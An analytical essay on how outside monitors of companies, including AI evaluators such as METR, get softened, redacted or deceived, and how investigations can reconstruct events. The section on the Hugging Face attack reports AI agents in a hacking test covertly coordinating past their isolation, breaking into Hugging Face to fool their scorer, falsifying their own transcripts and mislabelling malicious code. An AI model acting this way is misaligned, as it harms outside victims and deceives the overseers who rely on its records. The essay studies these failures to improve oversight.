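Promontory, a firm with many former regulators on its staff, worked for Standard Chartered a few years after Deloitte did. The department's 2015 report on the firm describes many small edits rather than one large reversal. Promontory's drafts contained blunter language and warning signs that were missing from the reports regulators received. The department found that Promontory had made changes to "soften" and "tone down" its reports and to avoid further questions. Some of these changes came from the bank or its lawyers, and Promontory made others on its own initiative.

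The department first moved to cut off Promontory's access to confidential supervisory information, which it needed for much of its New York work. Promontory defended its reports and said it would go to court. Two weeks later it agreed to pay $15 million and take on no new work of this kind for six months. It also acknowledged that in some instances it had not met the department's "current requirements" for consultants, but did not admit that it had broken the standards of the time.

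An objection from Standard Chartered was enough to get Deloitte to soften its report, and Promontory sometimes softened its reporting without one. A contract that denies the supervised party editorial control therefore removes only one source of softening, because a monitor that wants to be hired again can still soften the report on its own. The department brought these cases years after it and other regulators had received the reports, even though it had legal powers to demand drafts and emails, which the public does not have over an AI evaluator.

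### What the AI companies asked for

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

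Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve the reports of new evaluators while they learned how its models worked and the two sides built a relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

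The people who described the talks were anonymous and may have wanted to influence them. Still, Anthropic's reply supports part of their account, because a right to approve a new evaluator's report is editorial control. Despite its denial, OpenAI may still be able to block parts of a report. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. If the contract counts all of it as confidential, a company can block any important sentence without having the right to approve the full text.

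Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in that September's open letter, which more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed at the end of the month included independent evaluation among its four measures but did not specify how the evaluation should work, so each company had to negotiate its own terms.

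### The terms Anthropic announced

On 15 October, in the same week that the negotiations became public, Anthropic published terms for METR that were much closer to Amodei's promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question them in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Clubic adds that the two sides set the categories of redaction in advance. In return, METR's embedded team accepts binding confidentiality agreements and does not share its work with METR colleagues, including those on other projects with Anthropic.

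Newer evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic says it will consider wider publication rights once SecureBio's current review is finished.

Anthropic wants to check that a new partner can keep secrets, which justifies limiting the partner's access but is a weaker reason for controlling the report's text. A right to redact secrets would keep them out of the report as well as a right to approve the text would, and neither would stop an evaluator from telling a rival in private. Approval also gives Anthropic control over everything in the report that is not secret, so readers of a favourable review from SecureBio could not tell whether an earlier draft was harsher.

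### The missing evidence in METR's November report

METR's assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out on 5 November under older terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, not just information in agreed categories. METR gave the company a full report of about 100 pages. According to METR's posts, quoted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version.

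The detailed list of what METR had been allowed to see was redacted, and METR replaced it with a summary. thezvi notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether progress could keep accelerating, was also redacted. The report kept the main estimate, that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and the test scores behind it. METR said the redactions limited how much it could say about more detailed estimates.

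METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, and to say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether the findings depended substantially on the redacted material. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report, includes METR's statement on how it used these rights. METR drew up a table of the key evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said that this table and other notes in the text accounted for every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but that some were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

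A reader can therefore see roughly where the gaps are but can't redo the reasoning. METR says that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. A careful reader of the full report could therefore have disagreed with METR. The public version gives readers little basis for doing so, which is why METR conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

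thezvi takes METR to be hinting that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the visible one. This is possible, since METR found the missing evidence more informative than what it could print. But informative evidence can also cut against a conclusion or widen the doubt around it, and METR's remarks about conflicting interpretations make that reading at least as natural. Readers who fill the gaps with what they already believed will come away more confident without having learned anything.

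### What other METR reports disclosed

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts, calls that work an "independent, predeployment evaluation". "Independent" is a fair description of the evidence, since METR ran its own tests, but it fits the summary less well. The November report has visible gaps and looks far more censored than the September one, but it came with the freedom to publish overall conclusions, whereas readers may not be able to tell that a summary has been edited. Nothing suggests that Anthropic changed the September findings.

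Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the public text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covers the risks from AI agents inside those companies. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use. A week before publication, METR sent all four a draft as a courtesy. It then made minor changes for accuracy and added some information the companies supplied. This is about as close as such arrangements come to limiting companies to factual corrections.

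Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. The report names four participants, but a fifth could have joined, disliked its private report and left without readers knowing. Such an exit hides all of a company's results, so it can mislead readers about the industry more than any single redaction.

METR was unusually frank about its own restraint in that report. It pushed back on redactions only when it thought them important, and mentioned them in the text only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided comparisons that would make one company look worse than another. It also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says its need for good working relationships affected such decisions, although an editor might cut the same claims from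 any report.

METR and Redwood Research likewise edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their August report on the attack on Hugging Face after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They disclosed these changes and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. According to Reuters, they also said that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

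Promontory got into trouble for making changes of tone that a client suggested. METR and Redwood also made such changes, but they disclosed them at the time, and their report was hardly flattering to OpenAI. Readers still can't see the original, so they know only that the tone changed.

A short list of what was removed can be more useful than a general assurance, because readers can judge from it whether the missing material sounds important. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, answering for METR on the forum LessWrong, said that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of them had affected the conclusions. In November 2026 METR could offer a similar list, but it could not give the same reassurance that the redactions had not affected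 its conclusions.

### The case for redaction

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that his company had "redacted a lot" of the November report and that this made METR's work harder to check. In remarks quoted by ETV Bharat, he said the company did so because the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was studying.

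The second reason would hold even if Anthropic cared nothing for its profits. If one training technique accounted for much of the acceleration, naming it could help other developers accelerate too. Fears about leaks also have some precedent. The department's settlement with Deloitte records that a senior employee sent Standard Chartered confidential reports about other banks that were Deloitte's clients. Developers in the 2026 talks discussed having staff watch embedded evaluators at work and barring the evaluators from serving two companies at once.

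McCandlish's argument is strong for methods but weaker for results. A rival could use a description of a technique, but it would learn little from hearing that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Estimates broken down by type of research fall in between, because they could show a rival where to look. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and a company that wanted to hide bad news would give the same explanation as one protecting a secret. It is unclear whether a safeguard could tell these cases apart without publishing the secret.

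Agreeing in advance on what a company may redact helps prevent the crudest abuse. A company that has agreed to redact only customer data, security details and training methods can't later declare an embarrassing incident confidential. Fixed categories help less when the same fact is both a secret and evidence of a risk. Anthropic regards information about training and computing power as trade secrets, and a category that covered both might have allowed most of the November redactions. It would be better to define categories by what a rival could do with a passage than by its subject. "Instructions that would let another developer reproduce a training method" is narrower than "information about training", and it would still allow the monitor to say how much difference the method made.

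Even honest redactions within agreed categories can bias a report. Suppose a monitor has five worrying pieces of evidence and five reassuring ones, and four of the worrying ones describe training methods. After those four are redacted, the reader sees five reassuring pieces and one worrying one. If the monitor notes that the redactions mattered, the reader knows not to trust that balance, and the company reveals no secrets. Every contract should give the monitor the right to include such a note. The note would help more if the monitor could also say whether the missing evidence made it more or less worried, although with evidence as ambiguous as November's, the monitor may not have a simple answer.

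The reader still has to trust the monitor's account of what it can't show. Giving an unredacted copy to a second, trusted body addresses this, and METR has already reviewed Anthropic's own reports in this way. In 2025 METR read the pilot sabotage report with and without its redactions, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) did the same kind of check on the report about Claude Opus 4.6, asking among other things whether the redactions were too broad and whether they changed the overall picture.

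The arrangement has also caught a problem. After reading the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data, METR said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in ETV Bharat). That statement did not reveal to rivals how to train a model. But the second reader must be assigned to compare the versions. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered the February report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

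METR's own November report needs a reader of this kind. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full text. A committee of politicians may be bad at keeping a training secret, and a government testing institute with technical staff and secure premises would be a better choice. Whoever holds the copy must be able to say publicly that the redacted version misleads, and must not depend on the developer's goodwill for future work. Otherwise the second reader has the same reasons to hold back as the first.

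Even an unredacted final report would not reveal softening like Promontory's, which happened before the final version existed, so the trusted body would also need the drafts and the company's comments on them. The Deloitte settlement set out a simpler partial remedy for later engagements, requiring the consultant's final report to name everyone at the bank who had substantively reviewed or commented on the draft findings. An AI evaluator could publish the same list by job title. Readers could then treat a report differently if the comments came from the communications department instead of the engineers.

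## Establishing afterwards what happened

Drafts and comments can show how a report changed, but only if somebody kept them. Without records, an inquiry has to rely on later accounts, as one did after the sheriff's office destroyed the log of Epstein's visitors. Those accounts can be false even when the witness isn't lying, and the witness may have no way of noticing the error.

### How honest witnesses go wrong

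People forget most of an ordinary day and fill the gaps with what usually happens. An inspector who always tries the fire exits will probably recall trying them on the day of the fire. Her routine is some evidence that she did, but inquiries tend to be about days when someone did not follow the routine.

Knowing how things turned out also changes what people think they could have foreseen. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the chance of each outcome without being told what had happened. Fischhoff told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had occurred. On average, people who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those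 told the British had won gave it 57 per cent. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated how likely it had been.

An evaluator may come to believe afterwards that she had doubted a model all along. Investigators may decide that a warning was obvious even though it was one of dozens that looked the same.

Witnesses also change each other's accounts. Gabbert, Memon and Allan tested this in *Memory Conformity* (2003) by showing pairs of people films of the same event from different angles. A young woman entered an empty office, and only one of the films showed her taking money from a wallet. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen, and afterwards everyone took a memory test alone. Of the people who had talked, 71 per cent reported at least one detail they could only have got from their partner. Among those in this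 group whose film did not show the theft, 60 per cent said she was guilty.

The experiment used a short film and an immediate test, so the rate may differ for colleagues recalling real work. It also did not show whether people's memories had changed or they just trusted their partner. Either way, the second statement is no longer independent of the first, so an investigator may learn little more from two matching statements than from one, as with two AI systems that miss the same things.

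Fear of blame makes each of these errors worse, since it gives a witness a reason to prefer one version of an uncertain memory. It also gives some witnesses a reason to lie.

### The documents KPMG staff made for an inspection

Investigators usually trust a document written at the time over a witness, so a false document can do more damage than false testimony. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG produced several false documents for the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK and inspects a selection of their audits. The documents were for a 2015 inspection of KPMG's audit of the technology company Regenersis and a 2017 inspection of its audit of the construction company Carillion, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

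A disciplinary tribunal heard the case in 2022. According to *The FRC Disciplinary Tribunal's Decision in KPMG* (Highley, Bubb Humfryes and Grantham, 2023), the tribunal found that members of the audit teams altered documents and created new ones during the inspections. They then told the inspectors that the documents dated from the audits and that the team had accidentally left them off the file.

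The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) describes how staff in the Regenersis case created a paper on goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. In the Carillion case, staff created minutes of year-end meetings and a paper on how the team had chosen construction contracts to test. The goodwill and contracts papers contained false claims that the auditors had done certain work.

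The tribunal found that staff had misled the inspectors about when and how they wrote the minutes, but a separate allegation about the minutes' content was not proved. Some of that content may therefore have been accurate. The minutes were still false evidence, because a minute written during an inspection is a later account by someone who already knows what the inspector is looking for.

The people involved were not equally to blame. The tribunal found that the most junior, Pratik Paw, had followed his manager's instructions without question, and had acted without integrity but not dishonestly. Peter Meehan, the partner, had previously blamed junior staff for the forgeries, according to City A.M.'s *KPMG faces record £14.4m fine after auditors misled watchdog during Carillion inspection*. The tribunal found that he had assisted or encouraged the creation of the minutes and had been a party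 to dishonestly misleading the inspectors. Stuart Smith, the director who led the Regenersis audit, settled before the hearing and admitted in the FRC's *Settlement with KPMG LLP and Stuart Smith* (2022) that he had been reckless about whether his statements to the inspectors were misleading. Investigators can miss recklessness, which falls between an honest mistake and a lie, if they ask only whether a witness knew the truth.

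The inspections exposed none of this. KPMG reported the Carillion matter to the FRC in 2018 and the Regenersis matter in 2019, about four years after that inspection. The tribunal believed that the misconduct came to light only because of those reports. It also called the emails and other documents from the time, which KPMG supplied, "fundamental" to its decisions. The emails mattered because people who had helped to create a false record were now giving competing accounts of who was responsible. Even so, Compliance Week's *Clarity lacking in tribunal report on KPMG’s Carillion, Regenersis failings* complained that the tribunal's report explained how staff had doctored the records but not why.

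A note written late is not necessarily a forgery. In another KPMG case, a partner wrote a note of a crucial meeting about 13 months afterwards, in response to an investigation by the Pensions Regulator. The FRC's *Publication of the report of the Disciplinary Tribunal* lists this among serious failures to co-operate. Such a note can be useful if it includes the date it was written and the reason for writing it. Without these, readers will mistake it for a record made at the time.

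### Closing the audit file

American rules make this kind of deception harder by requiring auditors to close the file soon after the audit. The rules are in AS 1215, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. The auditor must finish the work and obtain the evidence before releasing the report, and then has a short time to assemble the final file.

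For about 20 years, audit firms had 45 days after releasing a report to complete the file, but an amendment adopted in 2024 cut the limit to 14 days. For firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, the new limit applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. For smaller firms, it applies to years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. A large firm that releases its report on a company's 2025 accounts on 1 March 2026 must complete the file by 15 March.

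After the deadline for assembling the audit file, the auditor may not delete anything from it. The auditor may add a document, but must record the date, who prepared the addition and the reason for it. The auditor must keep the file for seven years. Auditors of private American companies have 60 days to assemble the file, which is also the normal limit under the UK standard.

Under these rules, someone who produces a missing paper during an inspection has to label it as late or lie about its date. The lie is easier to catch if software locks the file and records every addition, because the audit team then doesn't control the dates. Following the rules doesn't prove that the original contents were true, because an auditor can still invent a measurement before the deadline.

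An evaluator of AI models could get similar protection by giving an outside body a *cryptographic hash* of its file on the day it reports. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file, and changing even one word of the file produces a different string. The outside body could later use the hash to confirm that the file had not changed, without ever seeing the secrets in it.

### A procedure for reconstructing events

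An investigator who arrives after the event can limit these errors by working in the following order.

1. *Preserve the records.* Suspend routine deletion and copy the logs, messages and drafts before asking anyone to explain them. Write down when each copy was made and who could have altered the original before then.
2. *Take separate statements.* Each person should give an account before reading or hearing anyone else's. Ask for a free account first and show documents only afterwards. Also ask whom the witness has already talked to and what they have read about the event.
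3. *Tie each claim to a dated record.* When judging what somebody should have known, use only records that existed at that point. Mark any claim that rests on memory alone.
4. *Note each speaker's stake.* A statement that hurts the speaker usually deserves more weight than one that helps, though a small admission can distract from a larger failing.
5. *Mark what nobody can recover.* "The log shows no visitor" and "there is no log" are different findings, and a summary can easily turn the second into the first.

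Separate statements are hardest to get in an emergency, because the people closing a security breach have to talk to each other. Before their first meeting, each of them could take five minutes to write a dated note. The notes would be incomplete, but they would show what each person believed before hearing from the others.

### The records of the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more records than most events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs it from the records of the AI agents. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. The agents found they could leave messages in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the main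 message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI supplied two main sets of records. One was a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

On its first visit, at the end of July, METR began with about 80 transcripts and later received about 200 more. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. On its second visit, METR tested whether the set was complete by taking random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Of the 15 sampled messages about the attack, METR could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Its own larger test suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

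OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR already had some of them. It repeated its test with 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and believed that six more came from agents in the set. It estimated that it now had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

Other investigators could copy this test, because it compares two records instead of relying on the supervised party's assurance that nothing is missing. The test made a large difference here. METR discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. It also learned that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

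The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so METR estimated the times from moments when an agent checked a clock. METR tested this method by hiding known times and predicting each from the others. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out. The estimates are good enough to establish the order of most events, but not to settle which of two agents acted first where clock readings are sparse.

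### What METR could not check

METR and Redwood could not read all of the transcripts in their six days at OpenAI, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise them, with about $400,000 in free credits. METR says that the model made mistakes that took some time to catch. It once left a large amount of data out of a chart, and once reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

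About 5 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR did not notice the model lying but could not rule out that it had given a misleading picture. A different company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to let it read the transcripts.

METR also depended on OpenAI for the records. It could request data but not retrieve it, and it relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no sign of redaction. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator powers over the system that held it, so they could have changed messages before the copy was made. An earlier copy would have ruled this out. METR thinks such changes are unlikely, because it never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message and the agents had little reason to.

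OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well its staff responded. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had acknowledged that an investigation covering causes in training could take weeks or months.

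### Comparing METR's account with OpenAI's

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR. The two reports agree on the main events. Both say that an unreleased research model did most of the damage and GPT-5.6 Sol a smaller part, that an agent shared exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and that the break-in began on 11 July.

The agreement between METR's and OpenAI's accounts is weaker support than agreement between independent accounts would be. METR worked from OpenAI's records and talked to nine OpenAI researchers, and METR's findings informed OpenAI's report. Hugging Face provides more independent evidence. It reported cutting off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access then.

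The reports emphasize different motives for the agents' actions. OpenAI says in its introduction that the agents were trying to solve the test, and in its account of the attack that they inferred Hugging Face might hold relevant solutions. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

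Some evidence supports METR's version, but it is weak. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully. Both motives were clearly common, but the ranking could change if a person read the same transcripts.

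OpenAI's report traces the first improvised message board back to May, during training, and says that the research agents that started a new one in July had been trained in that period. METR mentions the earlier boards but could not investigate them. OpenAI's account is believable here partly because it is unflattering for the company to admit that the behaviour had appeared about two months before the attack.

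| Claim | Evidence | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Transcripts, which METR compared with the message board | An AI model did the counting |
| The agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer | Reasoning that the agents wrote at the time | METR did not carefully inspect the model's sorting |
| Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production workers | OpenAI's report | The extent of the breach was outside METR's scope |
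| OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board before the attack | OpenAI's report | The response was outside METR's scope |

The last row matters most for judging OpenAI, and hindsight is most likely to mislead there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

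According to OpenAI's report, a security alert on 27 June led its staff to discover that agents in an ExploitGym test were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, and they shut it down. OpenAI added new protections and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July.

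It is hard to judge fairly now whether the on-call staff should have stopped the test in June. One way would be to show experienced responders elsewhere the June alert, mixed with others from that month, without telling them what happened next, as with Fischhoff's first group. If most of them would have stopped the test, the criticism would not depend on hindsight. But staff already knew about the message board in June, and OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incidents in early July. That is a failure to pass on information, which one can recognise without knowing about the attack.

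Successive accounts can also lose details. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) bases its timeline on a talk that OpenAI gave in early August. According to that timeline, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. The introduction to the later report says only that OpenAI made the connection after investigating and contacting Hugging Face about credentials. Both accounts can be true, but the earlier one shows more clearly how much OpenAI relied on its victim's response.

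### Why an agent's explanation is weaker than its log

An investigator who asks an AI agent why it did something will usually get a fluent answer. The model writes that answer after the fact, and may have no access to the process that caused the action. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example, tracing how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

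An agent can also lose its memory of what it did. During the ExploitGym tests, some of the agents' working environments crashed and reverted to an earlier state, and the agents' memories reverted too. One agent later found its own messages on the board and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. If an investigator had asked, it could have denied writing them without intending to deceive.

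Some descriptions were misleading from the start. For example, an agent that submitted malicious code to Hugging Face labelled it temporary network diagnostics. A log of what the code did would be better evidence than the label.

The reasoning that agents write as they work falls between a log and a later explanation. Like a log, it dates from the time of the action, and many of these agents wrote openly about cheating, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read it. It can still leave out the real reason for a decision.

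Logs are better evidence only if the agent can't change them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set, in which an agent had made the record show something other than what happened. In one test, the transcript shows a command to print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents wanted to fool the scorer. All the cases METR found were small and obvious trials, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. Developers should therefore record actions on a system the agent can't reach, and investigators should compare that record with one kept by somebody else, such as the operator of a server the agent contacted.

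### Keeping the verdict that a later one replaces

Investigators also revise their accounts, and readers can learn from the revisions if the old versions survive. OpenAI added dated updates to its original July statement on the attack. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections preserve a record of what an organisation knew and why its account changed, and that changing the statement silently would have been a failure.

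METR applied the same principle to its reviews of Anthropic. In May 2026 it published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The original review covers the report as METR first received it, and the updated one covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR recommends reading the original, and an appendix to each review sets out the differences between the two. When it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, METR also kept separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March.

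The original May review records faults that a corrected report might no longer show. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If Anthropic fixed the count and METR replaced its review, readers would not learn that the first version had contained a mistake in Anthropic's favour. Knowing about that mistake is useful when deciding how closely to check the next report.

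Keeping the original also makes it easier to judge separately whether its conclusion was correct and whether its evidence supported that conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report's evidence. Evidence that emerged after the model's release persuaded it, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

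## Checking and penalising the monitor

Relying parties rarely see a monitor's drafts or working papers, so somebody else has to check them. A monitor that expects such a check has a reason to report honestly, as long as the penalty for failing it outweighs the benefit of pleasing the client.

### When softening a report pays

Let *B* be the value to the monitor of keeping a client by softening a report. As before, let *L* be what the monitor would lose if someone caught it, including fines and other clients, and let *c* be the chance of that happening. For a monitor that cares only about money, softening does not pay when

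*c* × *L* > *B*

If *B* is $4 million and *L* is $25 million, *c* must exceed 4 ÷ 25, or 16 per cent.

To catch a softened report, a checker has to select it and then recognise what is wrong with it. A checker that examines one report in five and recognises half of the softened ones it examines catches only 10 per cent of them, so softening is still profitable. Examining one in three would raise *c* to about 17 per cent, which is just enough to make softening unprofitable. Leaving *c* at 10 per cent and raising *L* above $40 million would also work.

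Real penalties often come years after the work. In 2014, PwC agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $25 million over work done more than six years earlier. If a monitor discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, losing $25 million in six years is equivalent to losing about $14 million today, so *c* has to exceed 28 per cent.

The person who softens the report may also stand to gain and lose different amounts from the firm. Suppose a partner would earn an extra $300,000 by keeping the client and would lose $1 million if caught. She gains from softening the report if *c* is below 30 per cent, but her firm loses if *c* is above 16 per cent. A partner close to retirement may have even less to lose.

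A small firm can't lose more than it has. If it is worth $5 million, a fine of $25 million deters it no more than one of $5 million, and *c* would have to exceed 80 per cent.

A larger fine does little to correct bias in a monitor that sincerely believes its own findings, but an inspector can help by showing the monitor which evidence it explained away.

### Inspecting the auditors

The longest-running test of this idea in American auditing is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Before then, the large accounting firms reviewed each other. In January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Arthur Andersen announced that Deloitte had given it a clean review.

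The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of the firm's audits, read the files and question the staff who did the work.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors in countries that admitted the PCAOB's inspectors with auditors in countries that kept them out. All of them audited foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspectable auditors were already better. Countries that kept inspectors out may still have changed in other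 ways over the same years.

*Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that after the PCAOB published inspection reports on auditors outside the United States, the inspected firms gained about 4 to 6 per cent in market share relative to uninspected firms in the same country. Market share doesn't measure accuracy, but the result suggests that some clients will pay for an auditor whose work an outsider has checked, so inspection may make a reputation for honesty worth more.

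The PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. Such a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, though the client's accounts may still be right. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

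Inspected firms can also try to cheat. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB employees gave people at KPMG confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG staff reworked some of the files. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams.

The PCAOB's position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to fold it into the SEC. The provision did not survive in the Senate, but that July the PCAOB's chair resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman. The law that gives the PCAOB its powers remained in place, but auditors who doubt that it will last or have political support may expect a lower *c*.

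### BF Borgers

An auditor can stay in business for years after inspectors have criticised it. BF Borgers was a small Colorado firm with hundreds of listed clients, including Donald Trump's media company. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of deliberate and systemic failures in audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 filings since January 2021. At least three-quarters of those filings, the SEC said, relied on work that broke the PCAOB's standards.

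The SEC said that staff at Benjamin Borgers's audit firm copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and passed them off as new, and that some papers recorded planning meetings that had never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC permanently barred both from auditing listed companies.

PCAOB inspectors had examined the firm's work in these years and found serious deficiencies, but the firm had kept signing audits. In the incentive condition, *c* must therefore be the chance that a bad audit is penalised, not just noticed. If inspectors notice 90 per cent of bad audits but only one finding in ten leads to a penalty, *c* is 9 per cent.

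The $14 million in penalties came to about $38,000 for each of the 369 clients in the SEC's case. The ban was a far heavier penalty because it ended the firm's business, but by then investors had relied on its audits for years. An earlier, smaller penalty, such as barring the firm from taking new clients until it passed another inspection, could have limited the damage.

### Why monitors seldom face liability

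Lawsuits could expose some of what inspectors miss. Eckstein and Shapira's *Compliance Gatekeepers* explains why this rarely happens with the outside firms that advise American companies on compliance or investigate their failures.

The company that hired the monitor has the best evidence against it but often doesn't want to sue. The company's managers may be on friendly terms with the monitor. They may also fear what the monitor would reveal about them in court, since it knows who was aware of the misconduct and when.

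Shareholders have more reason to sue but less evidence. For most possible claims, they must offer specific facts suggesting that the monitor acted in bad faith, not just carelessly, before the court will let the case go ahead. The company holds the documents that could show bad faith, and shareholders usually can't demand them until the case has passed that stage.

The doctrine of *in pari delicto*, Latin for "in equal fault", can also block lawsuits against monitors. It stops a wrongdoer from recovering losses from someone who shared in the wrong. Courts often treat what guilty managers knew as the company's own knowledge, so the company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, can't recover from the monitor that failed to stop those managers. Eckstein and Shapira object that the company hired the monitor precisely to stop them.

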